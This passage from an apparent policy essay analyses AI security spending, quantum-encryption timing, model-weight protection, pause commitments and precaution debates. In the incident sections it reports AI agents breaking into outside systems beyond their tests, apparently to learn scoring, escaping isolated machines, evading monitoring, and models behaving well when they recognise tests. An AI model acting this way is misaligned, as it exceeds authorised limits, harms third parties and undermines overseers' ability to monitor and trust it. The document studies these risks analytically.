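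The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) makes the same point about companies in general. Cyberattacks on a company also harm people outside it, so the company can rationally invest less than would be best for society. Better information about the threat would not fix this, because the company in the example knows all the numbers and still spends too little.

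Companies may also collectively spend too much on security. If attackers move on to the easiest target, part of each company's spending only diverts attacks to others. For model weights, this seems a smaller worry than underinvestment. There are only a few leading developers, and a thief who can't get into one may be almost as happy with a rival's model, so the public's safety depends on the least secure developer.

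A government could make the company pay for all the harm that follows from a theft, which would in principle raise its spending to $90 million. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and a victim would have to show that a particular stolen model caused the harm. Mandatory security standards avoid both problems, although officials then have to decide what to require.

### Where the 37% ceiling fails

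The 37% limit applies to the expected loss of whoever does the calculation. The company's limit is $37 million, while society's, based on an expected loss of $1 billion, is $368 million. An executive who cites the rule as a reason not to spend more than 37% of the company's own expected loss leaves out everyone else's losses.

The ceiling also depends on how spending reduces the expected loss. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found cases that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but in which the optimal spending is up to half of the expected loss. If one technical condition is slightly relaxed, the optimal spending can come close to the whole loss. This happens when a company can buy almost complete protection and the last dollars work nearly as well as the first. If $95 million would remove an expected loss of $100 million, and every dollar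 removed the same amount, the company should spend all $95 million. Later mathematicians extended the 37% rule to many other formulas, but there is no data on which formula describes the protection of model weights.

The ceiling may also not hold when fixed costs are large. The model assumes that the company already has basic security and can add to it a little at a time, which isn't true of a developer that has to build a separate, guarded data centre before it gets any benefit.

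Attackers in the model don't respond to what the company does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits, and finds that the defender's best budget may be as much as the whole potential loss. That budget can also jump from zero to a very large sum, because a defence slightly too weak to stop a determined attacker may be worth little.

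The Gordon-Loeb model also leaves out time, though attacks tend to come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a flaw in widely used software. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) assume that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. In one of their illustrations, this makes the long-run rate of attacks two and a half times what it would otherwise be. Defences also age in their model, so the company has to keep spending to maintain the same level of protection. They find that a budget that responds to attacks does considerably better than a fixed one. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) adds that the original model ignores the arrival of new technologies, which is a serious omission if AI is about to change what attackers can do.

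The most important exception for AI is one Gordon and Loeb stated themselves. They assumed that no loss is catastrophic and wrote that the model was not meant for national or public assets. A company that could be ruined, or a society that could suffer irreversible harm, should spend more than the formula recommends. The model is still useful for thinking about a developer's ordinary losses, which set a minimum for its security budget.

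### When nobody knows the date

Security takes time to put in place, so a company also has to decide when to start. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for a similar problem, the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption.

Much of the encryption that protects internet traffic relies on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in any reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that replacing the vulnerable systems would be neither easy nor fast, and that anyone who needs long-term secrecy should replace them sooner than others. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once such a computer exists.

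Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *Z* the years until such a computer arrives. Mosca's inequality says to act now if

*X* + *Y* > *Z*

The last message under the old encryption is sent *Y* years from now and has to stay secret for *X* years after that. If a computer that can break this encryption is built within those *X* + *Y* years, an attacker who recorded the message can read it while it still needs to be secret.

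Nobody knows *Z*, but Shaw estimates it from a 2025 survey in which 26 experts put the chance of such a computer at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15 years. He fits one curve to the lower figures and another to the higher ones, which gives median arrival times of about 15 and 10 years, respectively. The table applies his curves to three kinds of data, using typical secrecy periods for each kind and assumed replacement times.

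| Data | Secret for (*X*) | Replacement takes (*Y*) | Total | Chance that the computer arrives in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card data | 5 years | 2 years | 7 years | 15–33% |
| Bank records | 10 years | 3 years | 13 years | 42–62% |
| Classified government files | 25 years | 5 years | 30 years | 93–96% |

For the government files, the inequality holds with either median, so the decision hardly depends on which experts are right, and the government should have started long ago. The case is even stronger if classified files have to stay secret for 50 or even 75 years, as they may according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). For the bank records, the inequality holds if *Z* is 10 and fails if it is 15. The card data count as safe to leave for now with either median, although a chance of 15–33% is not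 small.

The card data show that the rule is weak because it gives a yes or no based on a single guess about when the threat will arrive. *GAUGE* (2026) treats the choice as one of when to stop waiting. The best policy is then to switch once the probability of the threat passes a certain level. If the arrival date is known, this policy becomes Mosca's inequality. An official deadline therefore always implies a judgement about probabilities. The American standards agency NIST has proposed to disallow the vulnerable methods after 2035, which may be reasonable for short-lived secrets but is too late for many long-lived ones.

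Shaw instead proposes calculating what each year of delay costs. He multiplies the value of the new data sent each year by the share that an attacker can record, and then by the chance that a quantum computer arrives while the data still matter and before an ordinary thief has exposed them. If these figures are $1 million, 50% and 60%, each year of delay costs $300,000. An organisation can compare that with the cost of its other security problems and deal with the most expensive first.

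Shaw tried this method on four public software systems. In a national identity system, the files sent in by enrolment centres ranked sixth when he counted only ordinary theft, but first when he added the quantum threat. He put the quantum threat at about $800,000 a year, compared with $10,000 for ordinary theft. In a banking system, the order didn't change. His inputs are assumptions drawn from public documents, and no real losses confirm the results.

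He found that the arrival date explained only 3–17% of the uncertainty in the cost of the quantum threat, while the value of the data and the amount of new data each year explained 73–91%. An organisation that says it can't act until it knows the date may have a bigger gap in what it knows about its own records, and it could start to fill that gap immediately.

Attackers, too, would have to pay for storage and computing, and *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier official guidance did not model these costs. High costs would protect low-value traffic better than valuable secrets, because an attacker can choose what to record. For long-lived secrets, *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) is right to describe waiting as a decision to expose them.

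### Does the rule carry over to AI-enabled intrusion?

AI threatens data differently, by helping people break into computers or by breaking into them itself. An intruder who gets into a system in 2028 can take only what is on it then. Records that a hospital deleted in 2027 are safe, whereas an attacker with a quantum computer could still read hospital messages that were recorded that year. The secrecy period *X* therefore mostly stops mattering, and the rule becomes to act now if the defence takes longer to build than the threat takes to arrive, or *Y* > *Z*.

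For some attackers *Z* is already zero. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* describes analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. The threat also has no single arrival date, because each new model makes somewhat harder attacks possible. Under the inequality, work on any defence that takes time should therefore start now, which is correct but doesn't help an organisation decide which defence to build first.

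Repair is also usually quicker. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that organisations remove malicious software and fix bugs once they find them, while broken encryption takes years to replace. AI can help with the repairs. According to the Singapore Consensus, new AI capabilities abruptly raised the number of real weaknesses found in some critical software by over 1,000%. This helps if the people who maintain the software hear about the weaknesses first and can fix them quickly. If an attacker needs 5 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a hospital needs 60 days to install the fix, the hospital is exposed for 55 days, and the problem recurs with the next flaw. For most organisations, faster repairs are probably worth more than a better forecast of AI progress.

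Mosca's reasoning applies much better to equipment that its owners can't easily repair. Computers built into power stations and factories often stay in use for 10 to 20 years or more. A utility that buys one today has to consider what attackers will be able to do in the 2040s.

The case for spending before the size of the threat is known also applies to protecting model weights, because strong security takes years to build. If a developer needs five years to become secure against the best intelligence services, but expects to have a model in three years that those services would try hard to steal, it is already two years late. It can catch up only by building its security faster or postponing the model.

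### Security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers that a developer could probably stop. The resources below are RAND's rough guide to each kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker that the developer can probably stop | Resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
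| 2 | Professional hacker working alone | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND found dozens of ways to steal weights, and a developer that blocks all but one may still lose them. Its first recommended steps included keeping copies of the weights on a few well-guarded systems and giving fewer people access. These steps cost little compared with the value of a leading model. RAND thought level 5 was out of reach at the time, and that developers would need years of work and help from national security agencies to achieve it.

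The levels fit the Gordon-Loeb formula badly, since half the money needed for level 3 may not stop half of the criminal groups. A board may find it easier to choose which attacker it wants to stop and then estimate the cost. The choice should depend on what the model can do, because a state has little reason to spend $1 billion stealing a model when a free one is nearly as good.

Companies now describe such plans in public. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most of these commitments are voluntary. Google DeepMind's framework recommends higher RAND security levels for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop criminals and other non-government attackers, but its standard excluded sophisticated insiders. There is no public evidence that any developer has reached level 5.

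Governments have started to require some security, but they largely let companies decide how much. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the facilities that house them. The European Commission gained the power to enforce that duty in August 2026 and issued requests for information the same month. It can fine companies that give misleading answers. These requests can reveal weak security, but companies may need years to fix it.

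### What the 2026 incidents show about the threat

In the most serious known incident of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for many other developers. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI contained them, published a technical report and later paused some of its training.

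Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The earliest case was in April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic temporarily stopped external tests of this kind. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

Nobody can calculate the probability of a breach from these cases, because the public doesn't know how many similar tests ended without trouble, and the developers had asked the models to hack something, which most users never do. The cases do show that current models can break into real organisations without a person directing them at those targets. They also suggest that developers can be slow to notice, since OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents.

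Security plans usually concentrate on keeping thieves out, but in these incidents the danger came from inside the developers, which had not isolated their tests well enough. Much of the resulting harm fell on other organisations. This is the gap between private and social losses in the Gordon-Loeb example, and it gives governments a reason to set standards for how companies test dangerous capabilities as well as for how they guard model weights.

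The incidents may also be evidence about *a*, the effectiveness of spending. The Singapore Consensus concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. If so, the first improvements are cheap. With an expected loss of $100 million, raising *a* from 0.1 to 1 lowers the best spend from $21.6 million to $9 million and the remaining expected loss from $31.6 million to $10 million. This is encouraging for basic measures, but it provides little evidence about the cost of stopping a state attacker.

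### The costs of security

Perfect security would make data useless. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which would be safe from attack but impossible to use. Real security measures restrict use less, but researchers still have to wait for permission to use a model, work on computers without an internet connection, and share less with colleagues.

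The budget should account for these delays. If every dollar spent on security also costs the company a dollar in lost work, the best spend in the first example falls from $21.6 million to $12.4 million. With society's losses included, it falls from $90 million to about $61 million, which is still far above what the company would choose for itself.

Lost time matters more if safety researchers lose it. In Gan's model, a month of safety research removes about 8% of all later hazard. If security measures took a tenth of safety researchers' time for a year, they would lose 1.2 months of work, and the later hazard would be about 11% higher. The measures would also slow capability research, giving safety researchers more time, so the hazard could rise or fall overall. A developer can reduce the delay to safety research by giving safety teams quick, supervised access and reserving the slowest procedures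 for work that involves copying or moving weights.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. When a model's weights are public, independent researchers can examine its internals, repeat one another's experiments and find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. With a closed model, they can study only what the company lets them see. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report on its research progress limited outside checking in this way, and readers can't easily tell whether a company has removed something to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment. Tight rules inside a company can also mean that fewer employees are able to notice a problem.

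Outside testers don't need a copy of the weights, however, because they can run whatever tests they choose on the developer's guarded computers and take away only the results. The Singapore Consensus lists secure facilities for evaluation and secure access for independent third parties among its research priorities. Each additional tester is another possible leak, so a developer has some reason to keep the number small. But if the developer also chooses the testers and decides what they may publish, the public still has to trust the company the testers were meant to check.

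## Emergency plans and rules that take effect when evidence appears

Some accidents and attacks will get past even good research and security. Preparedness limits the damage they do. A government can also agree in advance on more expensive measures, such as a pause in development, that take effect only if evidence of danger appears.

### What preparedness buys

Preparedness helps mostly by making the response faster. Suppose malicious software escapes from a test and the number of infected computers doubles every day, starting from one. An unprepared organisation takes five days to notice, two to decide what to do and two to isolate the machines, by which time 512 are infected. A prepared one takes two days, one day and one day for the same steps, so only 16 are infected. If the infection instead grew by the same number of machines each day, the same preparation would prevent only a little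 over half of the damage. Fast responses are therefore most valuable against harms that grow faster as they spread.

Different parts of an emergency system shorten different delays. Detection depends on keeping records of what AI systems do and having staff who look at them. Incident reports let other organisations check for the same problem before it reaches them. Staff also need clear authority to act. An engineer on duty at night may have to switch off a service that earns millions of dollars a day, and if she isn't sure she is allowed to, hours will pass while she looks for an executive. Backups let a hospital restore its records and keep treating patients without its AI service. Staff need training to do all this, and rehearsals show whether they can do it and whether the backups work.

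An emergency team costs money every year but is rarely needed. A team of 50 people at $300,000 each costs $15 million a year. If an emergency comes once in 20 years, the team has to prevent at least $300 million of damage each time to justify its cost. Finance ministers are tempted to cut such a team after ten years without an emergency, even though the chance of such a decade is about 60%.

### Was the money for the year 2000 well spent?

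The largest test of preparedness in computing came at the end of 1999. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900 and get date calculations wrong. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem between 1995 and 2001. Estimates of worldwide spending usually start at about $300 billion. Most of the money went on finding and repairing faulty programs, but organisations also wrote emergency plans, and the American government built a $50 million centre to collect reports of failures.

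Very little went wrong, and power, banking and air travel carried on. But a ground station for American spy satellites failed for several hours, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them were wrongly told they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending on the Y2K bug was wasted. Countries such as Italy, and many small businesses everywhere, had done little and suffered hardly more than those that spent heavily. Months before the new year, some systems had already begun to process dates in 2000 with few serious failures, which was evidence that the danger was smaller than organisations feared. Quiggin thought most organisations could have waited to repair programs until they failed.

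Defenders of the spending answer that the countries that did little relied less on computers and used software that American and other suppliers had already repaired. If so, Italy's experience is weak evidence of what would have happened if nobody had acted. The comparison is better evidence about the last part of the spending than about all of it. Repairing the main systems of banks and power companies was probably worth the cost, but checking every minor office system probably wasn't. People who worked on the problem also credit the emergency plans from 1999 with helping New York's financial firms recover after the attacks of September 2001.

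Programmers in 1999 had advantages that nobody has with AI. They knew the date of the danger and how it would arise, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. They could also realistically have fixed programs as they failed, because most failures would have been visible and correctable.

### Triggers, measures and verification

A *conditional commitment* is a promise to take a particular measure if a particular trigger occurs. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to get around its safeguards. Such a promise needs a recognisable trigger, a measure specific enough to check, and someone other than the developer to verify both.

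Conditional commitments can help people who disagree about the danger agree on a policy. Suppose a pause costs $10 billion and the trigger goes off only if the danger is real. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 1% expects the commitment to cost $100 million, while someone who puts it at 25% expects it to cost $2.5 billion but also thinks the protection is much more valuable.

A developer should promise early to pause if evidence of danger appears, since it will have the most to lose from a pause when it has just built an impressive model. But the earlier it promises, the less it knows about what a dangerous model will look like or which safeguards will work.

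### The arithmetic of false alarms

In practice, a trigger also goes off when there is no danger. Suppose 2% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 models flagged, 18 are dangerous, or about 15.5%. Most alarms are false, even though the test is fairly good, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. False alarms also weaken the case for agreement, because a sceptic who thinks that no model is dangerous still expects the test to delay one model in ten.

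Pausing a flagged model can be worth the cost all the same. If a pause always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

0.155 × loss prevented > cost of the pause

so the loss has to be at least 6.4 times the cost. For a pause that costs $2 billion, that is about $13 billion. If the developer manages to find and repair the danger only half the time, the figure is about $26 billion. Without the test, the chance that a given model is dangerous would be only 2%, and the same pause would be worthwhile only for a loss above $100 billion. As with security spending, a developer that counts only its own losses may refuse a pause that is worth the cost to society.

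A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it again flags about 16 of the 18 dangerous models but only about 10 of the 98 safe ones. About 62% of the models that fail both tests are dangerous. If a short pause for the second test costs $200 million and a full pause costs $2 billion, ordering a full pause only after two failures saves the developer about $157 billion per 1,000 models, but misses 1.8 more dangerous models. The second test is therefore worth using to clear models unless each dangerous model it wrongly clears would do more than about $87 billion of harm. For a possible catastrophe, the developer should act on the first alarm or use a second test that misses far fewer dangerous models.

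However, the two tests' mistakes may not be independent. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model that does so may behave well in both tests. If the first test therefore catches only 50% of dangerous models instead of 90%, about one in 90 unflagged models is dangerous, rather than one in 440.

A trigger's sensitivity should depend on the measure it sets off. If the measure is closer monitoring, a developer can reasonably act whenever it can't rule out the danger. A trigger that cautious would be hard to keep if each alarm stopped development for months.

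### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known conditional commitment in the industry. It required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that, under the policy's original wording, Anthropic would temporarily pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

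The commitment worked when the measure was practical. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and it applied them in doubtful cases without waiting for proof. But Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy's third version, says the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

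In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it commits to delay development for safety in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
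- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. Anthropic must then do at least as well as they do, and delay until it can.

Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, and a halt by one country would face the same problem. But the new triggers depend on what competitors do internally, and Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell whether the triggers apply. In the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards, neither commitment requires a delay, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider one.

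Critics were more concerned that Anthropic could change the old policy than with the text of the new one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who welcomed an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". A participant in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did tie them to a mast. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic made the change openly and before it reached the higher thresholds, but a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can withdraw it as a threshold approaches.

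One trigger in the new policy, for AI that automates research, has since been met. Anthropic considers it met if AI could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of that automation. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, twice that rate multiplies it by 81.

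On 2 November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet this threshold. On 9 November it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models.

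Acting on a forecast is sensible if the safeguards take time to build. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include keeping complete records of its AI development, using AI to search them for signs of sabotage, and starting ambitious research on security. The plans do not include an automatic pause. An independent reviewer must examine any Anthropic risk report that covers a model over the threshold and leaves out important information. The reviewer may publish disagreements, but Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy still decide whether to go ahead.

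Anthropic also sets itself public goals with deadlines, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one about three months early. The goal was to develop a way to bypass its own biological-weapons safeguards at least as effectively as the combined efforts of the outside participants in its reward programme. The goal is unusually easy to check because it includes a comparison and a date, but Anthropic set it, ran the comparison and declared success itself.

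### What OpenAI's framework covered

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it, roughly, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. At that level, the April 2025 version calls for safeguards during development as well as before release, and for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards must achieve. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, so OpenAI's promises, like Anthropic's, depend partly on what rivals do.

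On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level. It began releasing the model two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities. The trigger and the outline of the measure existed in advance, but OpenAI decided for itself when the new controls were good enough.

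OpenAI's other large responses in 2026 followed incidents, not capability thresholds. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after another agent got limited access to the internet, it stopped most other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

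OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the September incident. It had moved training into environments without internet access and, to test containment, set its strongest models to break out of them, as *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. The models found ways to escape from isolated virtual computers, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it restarted training.

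The public learned of the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), neither group had verified the repairs. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing the agents' behaviour after July.

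### A delay that no trigger required

At the end of November, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

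Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, six weeks of ordinary safety research would remove about 11% of the later hazard if capability research stopped during that time. That reduction would be well worth having, though six weeks is far shorter than the 12-month pause Gan examined.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed losing ground to competitors as a risk for investors. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real, but outsiders can't tell how long it lasted or what Anthropic achieved during it.

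The table compares the main responses of 2026 with the companies' published policies.

| Response | Trigger set in advance? | Measure set in advance? | Who judged that it was enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's controls on Astra at the Critical level | Yes | In outline | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's training pauses in August and September | No | No | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | No | OpenAI |
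| Anthropic's finding on automated research | Yes, though revised in April and July | Yes, but without a pause | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | No | No | Anthropic |

The companies improvised most of their costliest measures, while the triggers they had written beforehand led mainly to safeguards, monitoring and reports. Improvising let OpenAI design its September pause around the fault it had just discovered. But a company that stops voluntarily can also restart whenever it feels pressure from competitors. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI can be built safely, "we would stop", without specifying what evidence would trigger this.

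The written triggers were mostly about what a model can do, but several of the pauses followed failures to contain a model. Companies could fill this gap fairly easily. For instance, a developer could promise to stop all similar training if an agent enters an outside system without permission, and to resume only after an independent reviewer has confirmed the repair. An unauthorised entry is much easier to recognise than a doubling in the rate of AI progress, so there would be fewer false alarms to argue about.

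### What the law requires

Some of these promises now have legal force. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines for first reports ranging from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The code also asks for independent evaluation in many cases.

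California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a safety plan and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

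California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published plan. This gives the plan's promises some force, but the fine is tiny compared with the cost of a six-week delay. The developer also chooses the triggers and can change the plan if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic meets the state's requirements partly through a separate compliance document, so the state may not be able to enforce the promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

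Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would go much further. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model, and regulators could block its release or even its training. Evaluators with the same kind of access as employees would work inside the companies, as some have begun to do at Anthropic. The law would provide the outside verifier that the commitments of 2026 mostly lacked. False alarms would still occur, so the regulator would have to decide how much evidence justifies blocking a model.

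### Recovering from harm or preventing it

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should rely mainly on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and should be wary of restricting AI. One reason is that a model often can't tell what a user intends. A fraudulent email may look just like an ordinary business email, so filters in email systems and browsers are a better defence than a model that refuses to write it. Another reason is that restrictions fail as powerful models become cheaper to build. They add that if only a few companies are allowed to build these models, a single mistake can affect everyone, and fewer independent researchers can work on defences.

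They therefore favour measures that help whatever happens, such as stronger computer security, incident reporting and protection for employees who reveal dangers. This is close to Quiggin's advice on the year 2000 computer bug. When failures are visible, limited and repairable, people can learn from the first ones and avoid paying to prevent many that would never have happened.

Emergency plans cannot reverse some harms, such as human extinction. An emergency team also cannot help if an AI system has already disabled the people who could switch it off. Even for lesser harms, recovery may depend on earlier decisions, such as whether the developer published the model's weights.

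Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a catastrophe would come without warning. They expect organisations to take years, often decades, to adopt AI for important work, which would leave time to notice and correct problems. Anthropic forecasts much faster AI progress, but adoption could still be slow, since a company can invent something long before hospitals or armies depend on it. Slow adoption is less reassuring about a model that one group could use to make a weapon, or that escapes during testing, because neither danger depends on wide adoption.

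The benefits of resilience are also easier to check than those of prevention. If there is a 1% chance of a cyberattack that would cost $100 billion, an emergency system that would prevent 80% of the damage is worth $800 million. On the figures used earlier for the United States, a preventive measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million would be worth slightly more, $1 billion. Officials can partly check the first estimate with drills and data from past attacks, but they cannot observe a change of one in 3.4 million. A government that funds only what it can measure will therefore tend to fund resilience and neglect prevention, even if prevention is worth more.

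## Does precaution stifle innovation?

Critics of precaution argue that it slows down useful technology and so does more harm than it prevents. This objection is about what precautionary policies do in practice, so unlike Sunstein's paralysis objection to the strong principle, it would apply even to a coherent principle.

### The case for permission by default

The best-known statement of the objection for AI is *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. They want governments to follow an "innovation principle" instead: encourage new technology, and regulate it only where other safeguards are likely to fail and the harm would be more than minor. Adam Thierer took a similar position in his book *Permissionless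 Innovation* (2014), arguing that people should be free to experiment by default and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Most innovations benefit society, and their risks are modest and reversible.
2. Markets, courts and existing laws can handle most of the harm when it appears, and targeted rules can handle the rest.
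3. Anyone can imagine a worst case for a new technology, and nobody can prove that it won't happen. If developers have to prove safety, governments will therefore block safe technologies along with dangerous ones.
4. The public loses the benefits of whatever governments block or delay. It seldom notices, because nobody can identify the patients whom an uninvented drug would have saved.
5. So governments should permit new technology by default and deal with specific problems as they occur.

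Castro and McLaughlin's main example is genetically modified crops. They cite research suggesting that these crops could have prevented thousands of deaths from malnutrition in African countries that delayed approving them. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) adds that the principle may distort regulators' priorities and serve as an excuse for protectionism. It argues that rules for particular uses of AI are better than general ones.

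The Trump administration has adopted much of this argument. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, and the administration has also tried to limit conflicting state AI laws. The Treasury added the fear of losing to a rival when it said in 2026 that America can't pause because China won't.

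The first premise is the weakest for advanced AI. Castro and McLaughlin accept that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, because a mistake there could be catastrophic, but they didn't think AI carried that kind of risk. In 2019 they called Elon Musk's warnings about AI "nonsense" and quoted a computer scientist who saw no chance of a robot army subduing mankind. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey now puts the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10%. If that is roughly right, Castro and McLaughlin's own principle supports precaution for the most capable systems. It still counts against precaution for delivery robots or software that reads biopsies, which can't cause a catastrophe.

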